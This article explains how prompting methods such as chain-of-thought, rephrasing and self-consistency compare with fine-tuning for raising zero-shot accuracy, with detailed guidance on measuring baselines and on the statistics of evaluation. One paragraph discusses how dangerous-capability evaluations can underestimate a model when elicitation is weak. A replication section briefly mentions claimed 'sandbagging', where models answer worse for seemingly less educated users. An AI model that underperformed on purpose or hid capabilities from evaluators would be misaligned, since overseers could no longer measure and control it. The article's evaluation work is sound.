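# Prompting versus fine-tuning for raising a language model's zero-shot accuracy

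## What zero-shot accuracy is and three ways to raise it

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, called the prompt. Its zero-shot accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly when the prompt contains no solved examples. Developers can raise this accuracy without changing the model, by changing how they ask the question or how they handle the replies. They can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often gives higher accuracy, but it takes more work to set up, and the original model might have reached the same accuracy with a better prompt.

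### From text to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary being the next one. These probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has set. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens, this gives

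$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. To produce a reply, software picks a next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply every time. Sampling picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so replies vary. The temperature setting controls how much they vary. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

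Many replies can end in the same final answer. One may include two lines of working, another ten, and another only the number. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that end in it. In this sense, a model with fixed weights is a function from a question to a probability distribution over answers.

Greedy decoding does not always return the most probable answer. It picks the most probable token at each step, and Baptista and colleagues point out that this can miss a reply that is more probable as a whole. Even the most probable reply may not contain the most probable answer, because many less probable replies can agree on a different answer and have a higher total probability.

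### What counts as zero-shot

The usual terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction in ordinary language and no demonstrations. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. Neither changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning updates the weights using labelled examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

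A fine-tuned model can still be tested zero-shot, although Brown and colleagues present fine-tuning and zero-shot prompting as separate points on one spectrum. A test is zero-shot if the prompt contains no solved problems, even if the model's weights were earlier trained on thousands of them.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model of 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions, then tested it on types of task left out of the training. It beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This test was stricter than the definition of zero-shot requires, because even the training included no examples of the tested types. A model's accuracy still counts as zero-shot if the model was trained on the tested task, and prompting and fine-tuning compete most directly in that case.

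Nearly all chat models in current use have already gone through this kind of instruction training. The "original" model in a comparison has therefore usually been trained to follow instructions, and its weights stay fixed from that point on.

### Where one can intervene

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, use a notation that keeps the text and the weights apart. Let $\phi$ be whatever text accompanies the question $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the reply $y$ is correct and 0 if it is not. The expected accuracy on questions drawn from some source $\mathcal{D}$ is then

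$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\phi)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Prompting in the narrow sense looks for a better text and leaves $\theta$ alone. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, usually under some plain and unchanging $\phi$.

Chain-of-thought and rephrasing both change the text from which the model computes its answer. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. A prompt can ask for it with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", which *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu et al., 2022) made well known. The model then computes the answer's tokens from both the question and the written reasoning. In rephrasing, a language model rewords the question or instruction while trying to keep its meaning. Two wordings that mean the same to a person are different inputs to the model, so they can lead to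 different distributions over answers.

The formula scores one reply per question, so it leaves out a further option, which is to draw several replies and combine them. Self-consistency does this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sample $m$ reasoned replies, ignore the reasoning, and return the most frequent of the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$:

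$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a).$$

The prompt and the weights are the same as for a single reply. The computation is not: Wang and colleagues drew 40 replies per question where their baseline used one greedy reply, so the model had to generate roughly 40 times as much text. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. (Their prompts contained solved examples, so these are few-shot figures.)

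*A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (Sahoo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists self-consistency under prompt engineering, even though it describes the method as "a decoding strategy". *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) counts ensembling, which combines several outputs, as one of six families of text-based prompting techniques. Grouping these methods with prompting is a reasonable way to sort the literature, but it makes the claim "prompting beats fine-tuning" ambiguous.

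The GSM8K scores that Kojima and colleagues collect in one table show why prompting and fine-tuning are hard to compare. With no examples in its prompt, PaLM scored 12.5% when asked directly, 43.0% when asked to reason, and 70.1% with self-consistency added, which samples several answers and takes a vote. A fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 33%, or 55% with a verifier, a further trained model that judges candidate solutions. The 37-point gap between 70.1% and 33% doesn't establish that prompting beats plain fine-tuning, because 27 of those points came from self-consistency and PaLM has three times as many weights as GPT-3. The table doesn't show how PaLM would have scored with fine-tuning.

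### One multiplication, four methods

Baptista and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5, a small open model with three billion weights, the prompt "Calculate 378*64". With greedy decoding, the model returned 24,072 instead of the correct answer, 24,192. The table shows this question under each of the four methods. The rows for greedy decoding, chain-of-thought and self-consistency draw on replies the researchers recorded, while those for rephrasing and fine-tuning only illustrate the procedure.

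| Method | What the model receives | Weights | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | "Calculate 378*64" | Original | 24,072, which is wrong |
| Chain-of-thought | "Calculate 378*64. Let's think step by step." | Original | Working, then an answer: 378 × 4 = 1,512; 378 × 60 = 22,680; total 24,192 |
| Rephrasing | "What is the product of 378 and 64?" | Original | One reply, which may be right or wrong |
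| Self-consistency | "Calculate 378*64", five times at temperature 0.5 | Original | Five replies, four of them correct; the vote gives 24,192 |
| Fine-tuning | "Calculate 378*64" | Changed by training on other solved multiplications | One reply, 24,192 if the training worked |

The working in the chain-of-thought row comes from a sampled reply to the plain prompt, which did not ask the model to think step by step. Another sampled reply skipped the working, referred to a calculator and gave 24,048. Models commonly reason in writing without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to show no working, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. Written working does not guarantee a correct result. When asked for 473 × 45, Qwen found both partial products, 2,365 and 18,920,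 but added them up to 21,385, which is 100 too many.

There is no recorded reply to a rephrased version of this sum, but Baptista and colleagues tested a much larger change to the text. They put a written multiplication procedure and one solved example before the question, which makes the prompt one-shot. Across the five products for which they print greedy answers, the number correct rose from two to four. With the added text, the model got 378 × 64 right, but it answered 6,128 for 874 × 25, which it had previously answered correctly. Five questions are far too few to measure a gain, but the new error is a good reason to judge a prompt on a large set of questions rather than on one it happened to fix.

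In the self-consistency row, the most informative of the five, four of the five replies were correct. This suggests, though the sample is small, that 24,192 was already the original model's most probable answer and that greedy decoding did not produce it. If the most probable answer had been 24,072, taking more samples would have made the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

Fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The developer trains the model on other multiplication problems, then asks the same bare question. The test is zero-shot because the prompt contains no examples. Suppose the model now answers 24,192 every time. The training may have taught it a procedure it lacked, or it may have raised the probability of an answer the model could already produce. For this problem, the five samples suggest the second explanation.

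### Could a better prompt have done the same?

When a fine-tuned model beats the original, a better prompt might have achieved the same accuracy with the original weights. We can partly test this by measuring how much of the accuracy gap between the two models prompting closes. Suppose a model starts at 40%, the best known prompt raises it to 60%, and fine-tuning raises it to 80%. Prompting gained 20 points and fine-tuning gained 40, so prompting closed half the gap.

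It is much harder to establish whether prompts can achieve the other half. Finding a prompt that scored 80% would show that they can, but a failed search would leave the question open, because a model that does not show a capability under one prompt may still show it under another (Nordby, 2025, *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*). Trying every prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different prompts of just 20 tokens.

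The available comparisons favour training. Tiwari and colleagues state that optimising the prompt alone typically cannot match the gains from updating the weights. *VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of models that write code in the hardware language Verilog, reports that strong prompts narrowed the gap to fine-tuned models for some base models, but that prompting alone did not reliably recover the gains from specialised training. Such results make it likely that training often adds something that is hard to get by prompting, but they cover only the prompts that researchers tried, so they do not rule out that another prompt could have achieved the same gains.

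Someone who wants accuracy with little effort or expense can mostly ignore that distinction. If a prompt captures most of the gain, there is little reason to collect thousands of training examples. *p1* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt optimisation, adds that prompts preserve the base model, are easy to deploy and often require no access to the model's gradients, the internal quantities that training needs. A good prompt is no use to this person, however, if nobody can find it. A 40-sample vote also repeats its computation for every question, and over a long period of use it may require more computation than a training run.

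A safety evaluator who tests a model for a dangerous skill and gets a low score from an ordinary prompt has learned little, because an undiscovered prompt might raise the score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends that evaluators estimate the score a model could reach with fine-tuning, better prompting or more computation per answer, using about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. Otherwise a developer may release a model widely and learn that its safeguards were too weak only when someone discovers a new technique. If fine-tuning raises the score, the evaluator also needs to know whether a prompt could have raised it as far, because then anyone who can type a question into the model could use the skill, not only people who can change the weights.

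## Measuring the starting accuracy

The share of the gap that prompting closes is a ratio of two gains, and both gains start from the same number. If the original model scores $S$, the best prompt raises it to $P$ and fine-tuning raises it to $F$, the share is

$$\frac{P-S}{F-S}.$$

With the earlier scores of 40%, 60% and 80%, prompting gained 20 points and fine-tuning gained 40, so prompting achieved half of the fine-tuning gain. If the grading program missed some of the original model's correct answers and its real score was 50%, prompting gained only 10 points out of 30, or a third. A starting accuracy that is too low exaggerates both gains, and it also exaggerates prompting's share as long as prompting scores lower than fine-tuning.

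Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that rewards some of a model's replies over others. Most reported starting accuracies well below the model developer's own figures or those of standardised evaluations. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model does when measured correctly, so the reported gain was not real. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) lists answer format and parsing among the causes of these discrepancies.

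### A procedure

A sound measurement takes five steps:

1. Split the questions into a development set and a test set. Write and choose prompts on the development set only, because a prompt that wins on a particular set of questions owes part of its score to luck.
2. Fix the rule that extracts the final answer from a reply, and apply the same rule to every model and prompt.
3. Write several prompt templates, which are versions of one request that differ in wording or layout, and average the accuracy over them.
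4. Work out how many questions it takes to detect the smallest gain that would matter.
5. Give every method the same questions, and compare the results question by question.

The third step matters because small changes in a prompt can produce "dramatically different results" from the same model, as Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) write in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*. Ariel and colleagues drew 24 templates at random for their main measurements and set aside another 24 to test the choices they made with the first group.

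The decoding rule should stay the same too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a true/false example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across questions. Sampled replies score 67% on average, while greedy decoding scores 75% because it always picks the more likely answer. If the baseline used sampling and the new prompt used greedy decoding, the prompt would appear to gain eight points even if it had no effect.

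### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

A program usually grades each reply by extracting the final answer from an agreed place, such as inside a box or after a marker, and comparing it with the answer key. Strict scoring marks a reply wrong if the answer is incorrect or if the program cannot find it. Lenient scoring, which Ariel and colleagues call content scoring, accepts a correct answer even if it is in the wrong format.

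Strict and lenient scores can differ widely. When asked for direct answers to GSM8K questions, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 125 billion weights, usually wrote the bare number without the box that strict scoring requires. It scored 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% under lenient scoring. With chain-of-thought, it scored about 97% under both. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by about 85 points under strict scoring and 57 under lenient scoring, and missing boxes account for almost all of the difference between those gains.

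Solved examples in the prompt can also make better formatting look like better accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, five solved examples raised the average strict score by 21.7 points but the lenient score by only 1.4. The models had mostly learned to put their answers in the box, which raised the share of replies in the required format from 56% to 99%.

Fine-tuning also teaches format, and it seems to do so early. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's strict and lenient accuracy through training and found that the formatting changes came first. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. Strict accuracy rose much further over the whole of training and also ended at 40.8%,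 so judging by the strict score alone would greatly overstate how much new ability the training produced.

Improvements in answer format are probably the easiest gains from fine-tuning to reproduce without it, since a clearer instruction or a more tolerant grading program may be enough. A comparison of prompting with fine-tuning should therefore report accuracy under both strict and tolerant grading. The strict score matters when software has to read the answers, but the prompt should then specify the format that the training teaches.

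Lenient scoring needs checking as well. Human raters checked 215 replies that Ariel and colleagues' strict rule had rejected but their lenient rule had accepted, and judged 98.1% correct. Some extraction methods are less reliable. *Same Answer, New Box* reviews research finding that fixed rules often score models too low on multiple-choice questions answered in free text, and that extractors built on language models make systematic errors of their own.

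### What counts as a direct answer

To measure what chain-of-thought adds, an evaluator compares it with a direct answer, usually obtained by asking the model for one. Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. They call this kind of baseline "requested."

Their alternative is a forced baseline. The evaluator starts the model's reply with the opening of the answer, here the command that opens a box, and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens. That is enough for a number but not for working through the problem.

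The researchers ran chain-of-thought and both baselines on 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion weights. The questions came from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. They repeated the experiment on six larger models and on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. For each model, they measured $w$, the share of requested answers that ran past 16 tokens.

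| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: average $w$ | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| Panel: pairs of models whose order flips | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| Qwen4-Max: $w$ | 76% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen4-Max: gain over requested baseline (points) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen4-Max: gain over forced baseline (points) | 6.1 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| Qwen4-Max: forced gain multiplied by $1-w$ (points) | 1.5 | 3.4 | 9.9 |

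On MATH-500, chain-of-thought prompting raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 2.7 points over one baseline (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over the other (12.5 to 19.5), with the same model and chain-of-thought prompt in both comparisons. The MATH-500 figures for Qwen4-Max come from 398 questions, and the other figures come from 100 questions each.

Most of the difference comes from reasoning in the requested baseline. Across the panel, long requested answers on MATH-500 were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and chain-of-thought answers 46.9%. A language model judge found a reasoning step in 68% of the long answers and in almost none of the short ones.

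How often the models reasoned depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On GSM8K, every answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy varied little, from 22.8% to 25.1% across the six wordings tested.

Because models differ in how much they reason without being asked, the choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most. When the researchers compared every pair of models, switching the baseline reversed which one gained more from chain-of-thought in about 20% of pairs, while switching between two random templates did so in only 4 to 8%. The choice of baseline can also change published conclusions. In eight series of models that differ only in size, larger models gained more on MATH-500 in seven series under the requested baseline but in only four under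 the forced one.

A simple correction accounts for much of the disagreement. Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought and $F_0$ its forced accuracy. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then requested accuracy is $R = wC + (1-w)F_0$, and so

$$C-R=(1-w)(C-F_0).$$

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, this predicts a requested gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Counting $w$ requires only the lengths of the replies, not an answer key. The correction reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order, out of the panel's 406, from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

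The correction works only where length is a sign of reasoning. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, many answers are long names, and the correction did not help. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only under lenient scoring.

Neither baseline is right for every purpose. Forcing an answer can change how a model behaves: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote any working on MATH-500, yet its lenient score rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began its reply. Ariel and colleagues advise measuring gains against whichever kind of direct answer the model will give in use. In a comparison with fine-tuning, the original model should also have as much room to reason as the fine-tuned one. Otherwise, the measured gain from training will include reasoning that the original model would have done if allowed.

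### How many questions are enough

A score on a finite set of questions is an estimate, and a different set would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model scores 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/198}$, or about 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 64% to 76%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions, and reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,100 questions.

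The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Benchmarks often include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into many languages, and a model that gets one of these right is likely to get the others right too. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Templates raise the same problem, since running 198 questions under 24 templates produces 4,752 replies, but the number of independent questions is still 198.

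The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The error bars for benchmark accuracy are narrower because they reflect only how the model's replies vary from run to run. A claim that a prompt improves a model's mathematics is about the wider population, so its error bars also need to account for the choice of questions.

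### Comparing question by question

Suppose the original prompt answers 139 of the 198 questions correctly and a new prompt answers 149, a rise from 70% to 75%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so a five-point gain could easily be luck.

When both prompts have answered the same questions, an evaluator can do better by counting only the questions that exactly one prompt got right. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that the other questions carry no information about which prompt is better. Suppose the new prompt fixed 14 answers and broke 4. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This is McNemar's test, and here it gives fairly good evidence of a real gain. If the new prompt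 had instead fixed 34 answers and broken 24, the net gain would still be 10 questions, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both prompts and others are easy for both. This shared difficulty moves the two scores up and down together, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The smallest true gain that a paired test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

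$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which the two methods disagree. With 198 questions, that comes to about 6 points when they disagree on 18 and about 11 when they disagree on 58. The test can pick up smaller gains, but it will miss them more often.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), Kotawala applied both kinds of test to 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired test needed fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size.

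Small test sets can miss useful improvements. On a 60-question test, a method that fixes some answers and breaks none must fix at least six for the improvement to be statistically significant, since five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a test of this size would detect a true five-point improvement only 8% of the time, and that detecting it reliably would take 157 questions.

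When replies are sampled, chance also affects whether each one is correct. Averaging several replies per question reduces this noise, and works best with pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives figures for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison with one reply per problem needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone lowers this to 8, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

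### Prompting techniques that did not replicate

In *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025) retested six zero-shot findings about prompts. These concerned chain-of-thought, emotional appeals ("This is very important to my career"), giving the model the role of an expert, repeating the question, having the model rephrase the question before answering, and "sandbagging", in which a model supposedly answers less accurately when the user seems poorly educated. They tested four commercial models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) and the open models BLOOM, Vicuna and Llama 3. On hand-checked questions from five reasoning benchmarks, almost none of the techniques made a statistically significant difference.

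A preprint of the study, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), gives detailed results for six models and five of the techniques, with 150 questions per benchmark. Adding "Let's think step by step" changed accuracy by 0% on average. The emotional appeal and the expert role each added about 1%, and neither gain was significant. Repeating the question significantly improved accuracy for both Llama 3 models but for none of the others.

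The averages are more informative than the individual results. At 70% accuracy, an unpaired comparison on 150 questions needs a difference of about 10 points to reach significance. Llama 3-70B gained 8.7 points from chain-of-thought on one benchmark, which was not significant (p = 0.14) but may well have been real. The same model lost 11.3 points on another benchmark, which was significant, but we would expect one or two such results by chance among 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The average over all six models and 750 questions is much less noisy, and it makes a large general benefit from chain-of-thought on these questions unlikely.

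Vaugrante and colleagues trace the failures partly to how the original studies measured their gains. Some studies used flawed questions. In the CommonsenseQA benchmark, for example, 10.9% of questions had punctuation errors. Some graded replies with rules that misclassified correct answers. The 115% relative improvement reported for emotional appeals came from picking the best of eleven appeals, which inflates the result. Averaged over all eleven, the improvement was 2.6% across the study's benchmarks.

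The models had also changed. Kojima and colleagues found large gains from chain-of-thought prompting on older models, but many newer models reason without being asked. The replication used what Ariel and colleagues would call a requested baseline: the prompt asked for the final answer after a marker but left the models free to reason first. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters without a request to think step by step and 931 with one, with almost no change in accuracy. The replication therefore shows that asking for reasoning added no measurable accuracy, but it is weak evidence about whether reasoning itself helps. Spontaneous reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 often did not reason unprompted and did not gain significantly either.

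A later replication on programming tasks, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), also suggests that the effect of prompting depends on the model. According to Ariel and colleagues' summary, newer GPT models gained less from structured prompts than older ones or even lost accuracy, while Qwen models continued to benefit from solved examples.

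## Asking for written reasoning (chain-of-thought)

In 2022, adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a prompt could multiply a model's score on mathematics problems. On newer models the same sentence often adds only a few points, because developers have trained them to write out their reasoning without being asked. Written reasoning still raises accuracy a great deal, but most of that gain now comes from training rather than from the prompt.

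### The original procedure

The zero-shot method of Kojima and colleagues runs the model twice on each question:

1. Put the question in the prompt, and start the model's answer with a trigger sentence such as "Let's think step by step."
2. Let the model continue with greedy decoding. This continuation is the reasoning.
3. Build a second prompt from the first prompt, the reasoning and an answer phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".
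4. Run the model again and take the first number it writes. For a multiple-choice question, take the first capital letter.

The second run only makes the answer easier to find. Later prompts often ask for both the reasoning and a clearly marked answer in one run. For example, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) told models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

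Kojima and colleagues mostly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic word problems. Small models gained little. With eight hand-written worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 scored higher still, reaching 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith.

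Accuracy depended on which sentence was added to the prompt. Of 16 candidates tested on MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" scored highest. "Let's think about this logically" reached 74.5%, and "Let's think" only 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as adding no sentence. The sentence therefore helped by leading the model to write out its working, not merely by adding words to the prompt.

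Some of the early gains came partly from the answer format. In the Coin Flip task, the model has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after four people each flip it or leave it alone. The direct prompt scored 12.8%, although guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. With the plainer answer phrase "The answer is", the direct score rose to 53.8%, and the gain from reasoning fell from 79 points to 34. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions, the same change turned a 42-point gain into a 2-point loss. The GSM8K gain barely moved (30 points with one phrase, 28 with the other), so the answer phrase explains little of the improvement in mathematics.

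### Why writing helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers, each computing from the output of the one below. Qwen-2.5-7B, for instance, has 28 layers. A layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but if one step needs the result of another, the two must happen in different layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out when it must answer immediately.

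Writing gets around this limit. Once the model has written an intermediate result, that result is part of its input, and the next pass through the stack can use it from the first layer onward. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens written before the answer, the longest possible chain of dependent layers grows from $L$ to about

$$L\,(T+1).$$

With 100 tokens of written reasoning, the number of layers Qwen-2.5-7B applies in sequence before answering rises from 28 to about 2,800. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the transformer's "effective depth".

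The reasoning has to come before the answer, because a token can influence only the tokens after it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a reply in which Llama-3.1-8B answered first. Asked how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks, the model began with "16 liters". It then calculated the correct figure, 15 liters, but kept calculating and returned to 16.

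Recalling a fact takes few dependent steps. If the model's weights contain the capital of Australia, the model can usually produce the answer in one pass, and if they don't, writing a paragraph first is unlikely to help. On this account, written reasoning should help most with questions that need intermediate results, and the benefit should grow with the number of steps.

### What the theorems prove and assume

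Feng and colleagues studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both using whole numbers modulo a prime. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer these problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer that writes out the steps can solve them at a constant size, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations.

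The impossibility result assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which is a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Circuits of constant depth can solve the problems in TC⁰, while those in NC¹ may need circuits that get deeper as the input gets longer. The result also assumes that the model stores numbers with limited precision, as real models do.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing is necessary. For an input of $n$ tokens:

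- About $\log n$ written tokens add little. The researchers know of no concrete problem that so short a chain would help with.
- About $n$ tokens let a transformer imitate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in.
- A number of tokens polynomial in $n$ lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those that a conventional algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

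The positive results here rely on an idealised form of attention (the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one) and on small changes to the standard design.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for transformers that compute with numbers of constant precision. With $T$ written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve, and its internal vectors need to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. They then trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, and a shallow model can learn it without written steps. The other three tasks appear to be inherently serial. One was composing permutations, which is like following cups as somebody shuffles them. The models needed only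 a few layers for these three tasks when they used written steps, but needed many layers or failed altogether when they did not.

These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights, or that a prompt will get an existing model to write the right steps. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned to solve the problems step by step through training on large numbers of worked demonstrations, not through prompting.

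The theorems also describe problems that grow without limit while the model stays the same size, so they can't predict a score on GSM8K. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a related bound would apply to Qwen-2.5-7B only for prompts longer than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

The impossibility results hold for every setting of the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning adds no layers, so training a model to answer directly cannot remove the limit. Kurtulush cites a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues whose results on ordinary problems are consistent with this. A model with six billion weights scored 20.6% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on full solutions, but 5.2% after fine-tuning to give only the final answer.

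### Steps and facts

Kurtulush tested the step-counting prediction on three models from the Qwen and Llama families. In the direct condition, a limit of 32 tokens (64 for the competition problems in MATH) left the models almost no room to write out their reasoning. The gains from asking for reasoning are therefore larger than they would be over a model that was free to reason unasked. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-32B on GSM8K, with questions sorted by the number of calculations in the reference solution.

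| Calculations needed | Questions | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Accuracy without written reasoning falls sharply as the number of steps grows, while accuracy with it hardly changes. The last row covers only 14 questions, but MATH showed the same pattern. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the benefit, because written reasoning raised this model's overall accuracy by 59.8 points on a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers, compared with 53.9 on the original. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the written steps from the effect of more computation, because a transformer has to write tokens to get more serial computation.

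Across the three models, written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH. It added 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. But ARC-Challenge is weak evidence that knowledge questions don't need reasoning, because the models already scored 82% to 95% on it when answering directly and may have seen the questions in training.

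A much broader survey supports the same division. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

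They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Commonsense and reading-comprehension questions showed little or no gain. MMLU improved, but up to 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. This sorting is a little circular, because a question can count as mathematical just because the model calculated in its reply. Even so, the result suggests that an average gain on a mixed benchmark can come almost entirely from a small group of questions.

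Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which part of the reasoning helps. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. It then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it in writing. In a third version, ordinary software ran the plan. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain, and most of it came from working through the steps, as the serial-computation account predicts. Running the plan with software usually worked better than either, so for arithmetic and formal logic, giving the model a calculator or a solver will often work better than asking it to reason.

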